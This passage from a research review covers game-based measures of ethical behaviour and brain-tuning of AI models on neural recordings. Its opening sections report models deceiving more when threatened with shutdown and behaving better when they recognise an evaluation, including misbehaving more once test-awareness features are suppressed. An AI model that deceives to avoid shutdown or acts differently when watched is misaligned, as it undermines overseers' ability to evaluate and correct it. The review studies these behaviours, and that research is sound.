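Threats to the model itself had a clearer effect in *Lying to Win* (2026), which tested three older models in a game. None of them deceived in the basic version, and explaining what counted as losing raised the deception rate to at most 1.3%. When the researchers threatened the models with shutdown, the rate rose to 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Qwen-3-235B, while GPT-4o stayed at zero.

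### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

AI models sometimes behave better when they are told they are being tested. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that the tractor game was an evaluation, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19% to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no significant change. Both models fell below 1% when the researchers told them that animals counted towards the score, so they were able to spare nearly all the animals. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values bias their answers, a note saying that the prompt was a test reduced the bias in almost every model that received it.

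Researchers can also interfere with a model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model was then less likely to mention being tested, and it misbehaved more.

However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. This uncertainty already affects evaluations. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

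Casey and colleagues expect models to be less deceptive when they know they are being tested, which would make their 73% an underestimate. But a model might instead conclude that nobody can get hurt and play harder to win.

Human volunteers also know that someone is watching, especially when lying in a scanner. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked people how much they had felt watched and found no significant link between their answers and how much money they kept, but only 15 people answered.

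### A standard platform for moral choices

*The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an online platform that reduces moral dilemmas to their basic structure. The platform shows each dilemma as a tree whose branches are players' choices or chance events, with points for each player at the ends. While one player chooses, the others predict the choice, so the platform also records what players expect of one another.

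The platform standardises the screen, the procedure and the data format. It stores each experiment's settings in a file, so another laboratory can rerun the experiment without writing code. Stanley and colleagues plan to make the platform compatible with brain imaging and want researchers to run field studies alongside the games. They mention pilot studies but report no results from them.

A companion paper does report results. For Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, 73 students used the platform to choose between two ways of giving points to themselves and another student. The researchers compared 526 formulas for how people might value the options. One example is

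$$U=V_{\text{self}}\,x^{k}+V_{\text{other}}\,y^{k}-\alpha\max(y-x,0)^{k}-\beta\max(x-y,0)^{k}$$

where *x* is the chooser's points and *y* the other person's. The two *V* terms show how much the chooser cares about each person's points, α measures dislike of being behind, β measures dislike of being ahead, and *k* allows larger amounts to count for more or less than their size.

The formula helps separate motives that lead to the same choice. Suppose *k* and *V*<sub>self</sub> are both 1. Anna also cares about other people's points (*V*<sub>other</sub> = 0.5), while Ben only dislikes being ahead (β = 0.5), and all their other weights are zero. Each can take 4 points and leave the other person 1, or take 3 and leave 4. Both give up a point, Anna because it helps the other person and Ben because he would feel guilty about being ahead. If the choice is instead between 2 points each and 1 for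 themselves with 5 for the other person, only Anna gives up a point.

Most of the students placed some value on a stranger's points but roughly nine times as much on their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, although they expected other people to feel the opposite. They took part for course credit, so they may not have cared about the points they gave away.

### What would a valid measure need?

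To measure ethical behaviour, a choice in a game has to affect a real person. Money is the easiest way to arrange this, since an ethics board is more likely to approve a lost £5 than a painful shock. But real stakes aren't enough, because a bluff in poker is fair even when played for money, since everyone at the table has accepted bluffing. Researchers also have to set up the game so that the other player can reasonably rely on a promise, for example by agreeing with both players beforehand that promises are sincere but not enforced.

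Acting well should also require the player to give something up, and the amount should vary. Suppose a Minecraft player has promised to deliver iron to a partner, who will earn £1 from it, but can sell the iron instead. If the player keeps the promise when selling would bring 40p but breaks it when selling would bring 60p, keeping it is worth between 40p and 60p to them. A single choice would show only whether the player kept the promise at one price.

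The game should also offer the same choice with no other person involved. If the player would give up 20p just to stop £1 from going to waste, concern for the partner or the promise accounts for only 20p to 40p of the original figure. *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money* describes a more thorough design. Participants made 176 decisions about earning money through painful shocks. On half the trials they would receive the shocks themselves, and on the other half someone else would. The money went either to the participant or to a charity for children with cancer. Comparing these conditions separates a dislike of pain from a reluctance to hurt someone else, and a wish for profit from a willingness to raise money for charity.

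Finally, the results should agree with how the same people behave outside the game. Researchers could overpay volunteers slightly and see who reports it, or ask them weeks later to do a small favour they had promised. This comparison needs far more people than a brain-recording project would have. If 50 volunteers showed a correlation of 0.3 between behaviour inside and outside the game, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.53. With ten volunteers, it would run from −0.41 to 0.78. It would make sense to test the game on several hundred people without scanners first, and record brain activity only if the game proves to be a valid measure.

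A game like Diplomacy could include a few promises that meet these requirements, as long as players know which promises are outside the normal rules of play.

### Whose ethics do the labels encode?

Someone has to decide which actions in a game count as wrong. The reference labels in MACHIAVELLI combine the judgements of several annotators. Mujtaba and colleagues discarded cases on which annotators had no consensus when they trained their classifiers. This makes the labels more consistent but removes the moral disagreements that might be most interesting to study. The power score also counts earning money, which many people wouldn't consider wrong, as power-seeking.

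Scoring behaviour with a formula also involves moral choices. Stanley and colleagues measure cooperation by how close the players' combined points come to the highest total available. In one of their examples, a player can either give both players 3 points or take 5 and leave the other player 1. Both options add up to 6, so both count as perfectly cooperative, although many people would call only the first one fair.

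A new dataset should therefore record what the player did, what they gave up to do it and whom it affected, and keep moral labels separate. Several groups, including the players and people from different cultures, could then label the same events. Researchers could study where the labels differ instead of averaging them.

### What could brain recordings add?

With the controls above, researchers could use paired recordings to test whether brain activity differs before kept and broken promises when the same amount of money is at stake. They could also test whether that activity predicts new people's choices better than the game log does. If that activity appeared as the player made the promise, it would be evidence about when the intention formed.

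Researchers couldn't use the recordings to decide whether a player was wrong to break a promise, because that depends on what the players had agreed and on a moral judgement about it. They also couldn't infer from activity in the amygdala that a player felt guilty. A result from a game about keeping promises wouldn't show that someone is honest in general.

Even a fairly good detector would often be wrong about individual acts. In Diplomacy, about one message in twenty is a lie, so 1,000 messages would contain about 50 lies. A detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 20% of honest messages would flag 40 of those lies along with 190 honest messages, so only 17% of the flagged messages would be lies. Researchers could still compare averages across many promises, but they couldn't rely on the detector's label for any single message.

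## Could the recordings improve an AI system?

A detector that is often wrong about single messages could still be useful for training, because training averages over many examples. The usual way to train on such recordings is brain-tuning, training a model further so that its internal activity better predicts recorded brain activity. Researchers have improved small speech, language and video models this way. None of the examples Mineault and colleagues cite used recordings of people playing games, and an attempt with recordings of moral judgement failed.

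### How brain-tuning works

An encoding model uses regression to predict brain activity from an artificial neural network's activity, without changing the network. Brain-tuning makes the same kind of prediction but uses the error to adjust the network.

Suppose researchers have a network that predicts a Hanabi player's next move, along with recordings of the player's brain. They give the network the cards and hints the player saw. An extra layer of weights, the readout, turns the network's activity into a prediction of the brain signal a few seconds later. They then add the error in this prediction to the ordinary training error:

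$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta L_{\text{brain}}$$

*L*<sub>task</sub> is the error on the network's usual task, *L*<sub>brain</sub> is the error in the predicted brain signal, and β sets the weight of the brain error in the total. If the network gave the player's actual move a probability of 0.5, the task error is 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5). If the readout predicted 0.2 for a voxel and the scanner measured 0.8, the squared error is 0.36. With β at 0.5, the total is 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.87.

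Training slightly changes the weights of both the readout and the network to reduce this total, repeating this over thousands of moments. The researchers then discard the readout, and the network runs without any brain recording.

Mineault and colleagues compare this to distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the internal activity of a larger one, with the brain in place of the larger network. But a developer can read every unit of a large network exactly, as often as they like, while a scanner gives one blurred, noisy reading every second or two.

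Choosing β is awkward because the two errors have different units. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) multiplied the language error by 0.1 and the brain term by 10. Their brain term was the negative of the correlation between predicted and measured activity. Raising that correlation from 0.10 to 0.12 therefore counted as much as making the right word about seven times as probable.

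### Speech models

The most thorough tests have used speech models. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from the *Moth Radio Hour* podcast. They tuned three kinds of speech model, each with about 90 million weights, separately for each listener. They trained on the brain error alone, without *L*<sub>task</sub>. They used only voxels with a high noise ceiling, which they could estimate because the listeners had heard the same story more than once. The noise ceiling would be harder to estimate from game recordings.

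They then tested the models on six tasks that involved no brain data: transcribing speech, working out the intent of a command, recognising single words, identifying the speech sounds in a clip, sorting sentences into three types, and recognising emotion. Brain-tuning improved performance on all except emotion recognition, where one kind of model got slightly better and two got slightly worse. These gains are impressive for 6.4 hours of audio, which is less than 0.7% of what two of the three kinds of model were originally trained on.

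The controls make the result more convincing. When the researchers shuffled the brain recordings in blocks so that they no longer matched the stories, models tuned on them generally did worse than the originals. Further training on the stories without brain data changed very little. Brain-tuning also generally beat training on the internal activity of a speech model about nine times as large.

However, the researchers got slightly better results on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most when they replaced the brain signal with the internal activity of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Moussa and colleagues take this as support for their view that brain-tuning teaches a speech model about meaning, although one of the two tasks was identifying speech sounds, which is an odd test of meaning. The result also means that a developer could have got the same benefit without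 a brain scanner.

Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, tuned one model on brain recordings from three people at once, with about 16 hours from each. On the same two tasks, the gains grew with the amount of brain data until they matched the gains from Llama 2.

The results on new listeners are more useful for planning a game dataset. The tuned model needed only about a fifth as much data from a new person to match the original model's accuracy in predicting that person's brain activity. Models tuned on one person stopped improving at predicting new people's activity after about six hours of stories, while models tuned on three people kept improving. For its results to apply to new players, a project should therefore record several people, even if that means fewer hours from each.

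Moussa and colleagues found that brain data improved larger speech models less than smaller ones when the amount of data stayed the same. A brain-tuned model performed almost as well as an ordinary one more than three times its size, but developers already know how to make models larger, and they can do so without scanning volunteers. All the speech and language models in these experiments are very small by current standards.

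### Text, video and pictures

Merlin and Toneva tested text models with up to about a billion weights on more than 200 language tasks. One of their two datasets came from eight people who each spent about 40 minutes in the scanner reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Models tuned on real brain data beat models tuned on shuffled brain data in every setting, but in some settings the original, untuned model did better than both. Part of the advantage over the shuffled version may therefore exist because tuning on shuffled data makes a model worse.

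They also did the reverse and trained models to remove whatever helped predict brain activity. These models still predicted words about as well as the controls but generally did worse on the language tasks. Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs to resemble the brain to be good at language. A simpler explanation is that the brain's language areas respond to grammar and meaning, so removing everything that predicts their activity also removes that information.

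The most relevant study for social games is *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva, 2025). The researchers trained an audio-video model on brain recordings of the six Courtois volunteers watching three seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, about 28 hours per volunteer. They trained it to predict activity only in the superior temporal sulcus, a brain region that helps people interpret social interactions.

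The tuned models became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, even on a test without clips from *Friends*. Further training on the same episodes without brain data didn't explain the gain. But the models were no better, and sometimes worse, at judging emotion and sentiment in videos of people talking to a camera. Policzer and colleagues also didn't train a version on shuffled brain data, so the improvement could partly come from a general effect of training on a noisy target. If the benefit doesn't carry over from sitcoms to ordinary people on YouTube, it's optimistic to expect a benefit from Hanabi to carry over to cooperation at work.

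*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that tuning vision models on brain recordings improved their match with the brain but consistently lowered their accuracy at naming objects in photographs. The match was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the recordings, so the models had learned something real about the brain even though their accuracy fell. However, Mineault and colleagues cite several studies in which training on neural data made networks harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs, a kind of robustness that matters more for safety than a few points of accuracy.

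### Moral judgements

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to apply to moral judgement an approach that others had used for speech. They used recordings from an earlier experiment in which people read short scenarios in a scanner and rated how wrong each action was on a four-point scale. For each scenario, the researchers took one to four readings from each of 1,024 brain regions.

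The researchers trained four language models, with 108 million to 864 million weights, on everyday moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, on the brain recordings, or on both. The table shows the average share of test questions the models answered correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Model | Moral questions only | Moral questions and brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% (7 runs) | 57.0% (35 runs) |
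| BERT-large | 59.2% (16 runs) | 62.0% (28 runs) |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% (18 runs) | 80.6% (4 runs) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% (3 runs) | 52.9% (9 runs) |

The brain recordings gave no consistent benefit. The differences are also hard to interpret because training the same model again could give a very different score. RoBERTa's scores with brain recordings ranged from about 53% to 91%, so a gain of 1.6 points is too small to show that the recordings helped.

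The training didn't make the models' activity more human-like either. After training on both kinds of data, the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity went from 0.271 to 0.273 for DeBERTa, from 0.217 to 0.213 for BERT-large and from 0.173 to 0.156 for RoBERTa. The models also predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control. Because the training didn't produce a model with more human-like activity, the experiment can't show whether such a model would make better moral judgements.

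Karpov and colleagues suggest that the solution is more data on moral reasoning and more effective training methods. A lack of data is a plausible explanation, since the speech studies had many hours of continuous recordings from each person. But it may also be that most of the brain activity in this task came from reading, and only a small part from the moral verdict. In that case, more data of the same kind would mainly teach a model about reading.

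### Brain signals as feedback for game-playing agents

In their 2024 survey, Mineault and colleagues listed training AI further on brain data as one of several proposals, many at an early stage. In August 2026, their examples of brain-tuned models came from audio, video and vision, and games were still a proposal. The *Shinobi* imitation networks aren't brain-tuned, because they learned from button presses and the researchers used the brain recordings only for comparison.

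The closest work uses brain signals as feedback instead of as something to imitate. When people notice a mistake, their EEG briefly dips in a characteristic way, which researchers call an error-related potential. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, had five people watch a program play three simple games: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg and finding the way through a maze. A decoder judged from the EEG whether each move had looked like a mistake, and the researchers used these judgements to add a second reward to the game's own:

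$$r=r_{\text{game}}+3e^{-n/80}\,r_{\text{brain}}$$

Here *n* is the number of games the agent has played. The weight on the brain-based reward starts at 3, falls to 1.1 after 80 games and is 0.15 after 240. The observer's reactions therefore guide the agent while it has learned almost nothing, and the decoder's errors have little effect later.

Agents learned up to 2.25 times as fast with EEG feedback. A decoder trained on one game also worked on another without retraining, which is encouraging for using brain data across games. But the games were very simple, and noticing that a cursor has moved the wrong way is much easier than judging whether a Diplomacy player has treated an ally badly.

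Santaniello, Russell and colleagues at Tufts University tried the same idea with fNIRS in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025). They recruited 25 people to watch or steer agents in *Lunar Lander*, *Flappy Bird* and a robot-arm task. Their classifiers distinguished good play from poor play with an average F1 score of 67%, where 100% would mean no misses and no false alarms.

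*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used the robot recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm. Using the decoded signal to adjust the agent's Q-values sped up learning, while adding it to the reward made almost no difference. The researchers also deliberately corrupted some of the decoder's outputs, and this reduced the speed-up.

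That test shows that accurate feedback matters, but not that it has to come from a brain. The decoder had learned from labels based on how close each action was to a near-optimal program's choice, so the brain signal was a noisy version of a judgement the researchers could already compute. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not reflect what the participants thought of the robot. Brain feedback would be more useful where no program can compute the right answer, but researchers would then need a decoder that transfers from another task, as Xu's did.

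The fNIRS signal also stopped helping once the robot succeeded more than about a fifth of the time. As with the larger speech models, brain data helped least when the model was already performing well.

### Whose conduct would the model copy?

An error signal shows that an observer thought something had gone wrong. A Diplomacy player counting on a ruthless ally might produce one when the ally spares an enemy, and an agent trained on that signal would learn to be less merciful.

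The same problem applies to any training on human brains, because they produce betrayal and aggression as well as kindness. Mineault and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that people wage war, favour their own family and political side, and are easy to manipulate. They also quote Descartes' remark that the greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices. Choosing an exemplary person to copy, such as Gandhi, wouldn't solve the problem, because it raises further questions about identity and values.

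They reply that researchers can copy only useful traits, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind, instead of whole minds. The *Friends* study gives this some support, because the researchers chose a brain region involved in social perception and the model got better at a social task.

But selecting theory of mind doesn't determine how a model will use that ability. A Hanabi player uses it to understand a partner's hint, while a poker player uses it to choose a convincing bluff. If brain-tuning made a model better at working out what people believe, the model could become better at cooperating with them or at deceiving them. *L*<sub>brain</sub> doesn't favour either use, because it only measures how well the model predicts the brain signal.

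Researchers could instead train a model only on selected moments, such as brain activity from players who were about to keep a promise. Someone would have to label those moments, and a model could learn from the labels without any brain data. The recordings would be worth adding only if they helped the model behave well in situations the labels didn't cover. Leaving out every betrayal could also make the model worse at recognising betrayal.

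Better performance isn't evidence of better conduct either. In the text adventures described earlier, the agent trained only on reward scored the most points and committed the most violations. Most of the brain-tuning results so far are gains in ability, such as detecting sarcasm. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, and accept that some attempts to copy human cognition could increase the risks. By that standard, better sarcasm detection is little evidence of improved safety.

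*Cognitive Dark Matter* makes a better argument, which is that current models make mistakes no person would make, so people can't anticipate them. A model that worked more like people do might fail in more familiar ways, which would make its failures easier to notice and correct. It wouldn't necessarily behave more ethically, since familiar failures include lying. Researchers could test whether its failures are more predictable by asking people to guess where a brain-tuned model and an ordinary one will go wrong.

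### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether game recordings improve an AI system, researchers could train three copies of the same model on the same hours of play:

- one on the game logs alone
- one on the logs and the real brain recordings
- one on the logs and shuffled brain recordings

They would then test all three on games that were not in the training data. A language model that reads a text version of each game would suit this test because it can process a new game without any change to its structure.

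Researchers should shuffle blocks of several minutes within each player's own recordings, so that the shuffled data keep the same noise, slow drift and differences between people. Only the link between the brain signal and what was happening in the game would disappear. They should also try the same number of β values for the real and shuffled versions, because extra attempts give a model more chances to score well by luck.

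| Result on unseen games | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Real brain data beats both alternatives | The recordings added useful information |
| Real beats shuffled, but only equals logs alone | Shuffled data did harm, and real data added nothing |
| Real and shuffled both beat logs alone by the same amount | The extra training target helped, whatever it contained |
| All three are equal | Either the recordings had nothing to add or the tuning failed |

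To separate the two explanations in the last row, researchers should check whether the tuned model predicts new brain recordings better than it did before tuning. If it doesn't, they have repeated the moral-judgement experiment and learned little about the value of brain data.

They would also need to train each version many times. The scores of the RoBERTa runs had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. With that much variation, they would need roughly 390 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement. If more stable training reduced the standard deviation to two points, 16 runs of each would be enough.

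Even if a model trained on brain recordings outperformed one trained on game logs, that wouldn't show the recordings are worth their price. Another copy of the model should be trained on eye movements and spoken thoughts, which are cheaper to record, and a further copy on the internal activity of a larger AI model, since Llama 2's activity helped as much as brain recordings in the speech studies. It would also be fair to compare the scans with game logs from thousands of extra players, collected for the same cost.

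The researchers would need to score skill and conduct separately. They could measure how often each model wins, how well it predicts its partners' moves, and how often it keeps a promise when it would gain more by breaking it. If brain data improved only the first two, the model would be a more capable player but no more ethical.

Researchers could already run a cheap pilot with the Courtois Mario recordings, since it would need only computing time. They could add a brain term when training networks to imitate the players, then test the networks on levels left out of training. This could show whether brain recordings help a game-playing network cope with unfamiliar situations, but it couldn't test ethical behaviour because Mario has no partners to help or betray.
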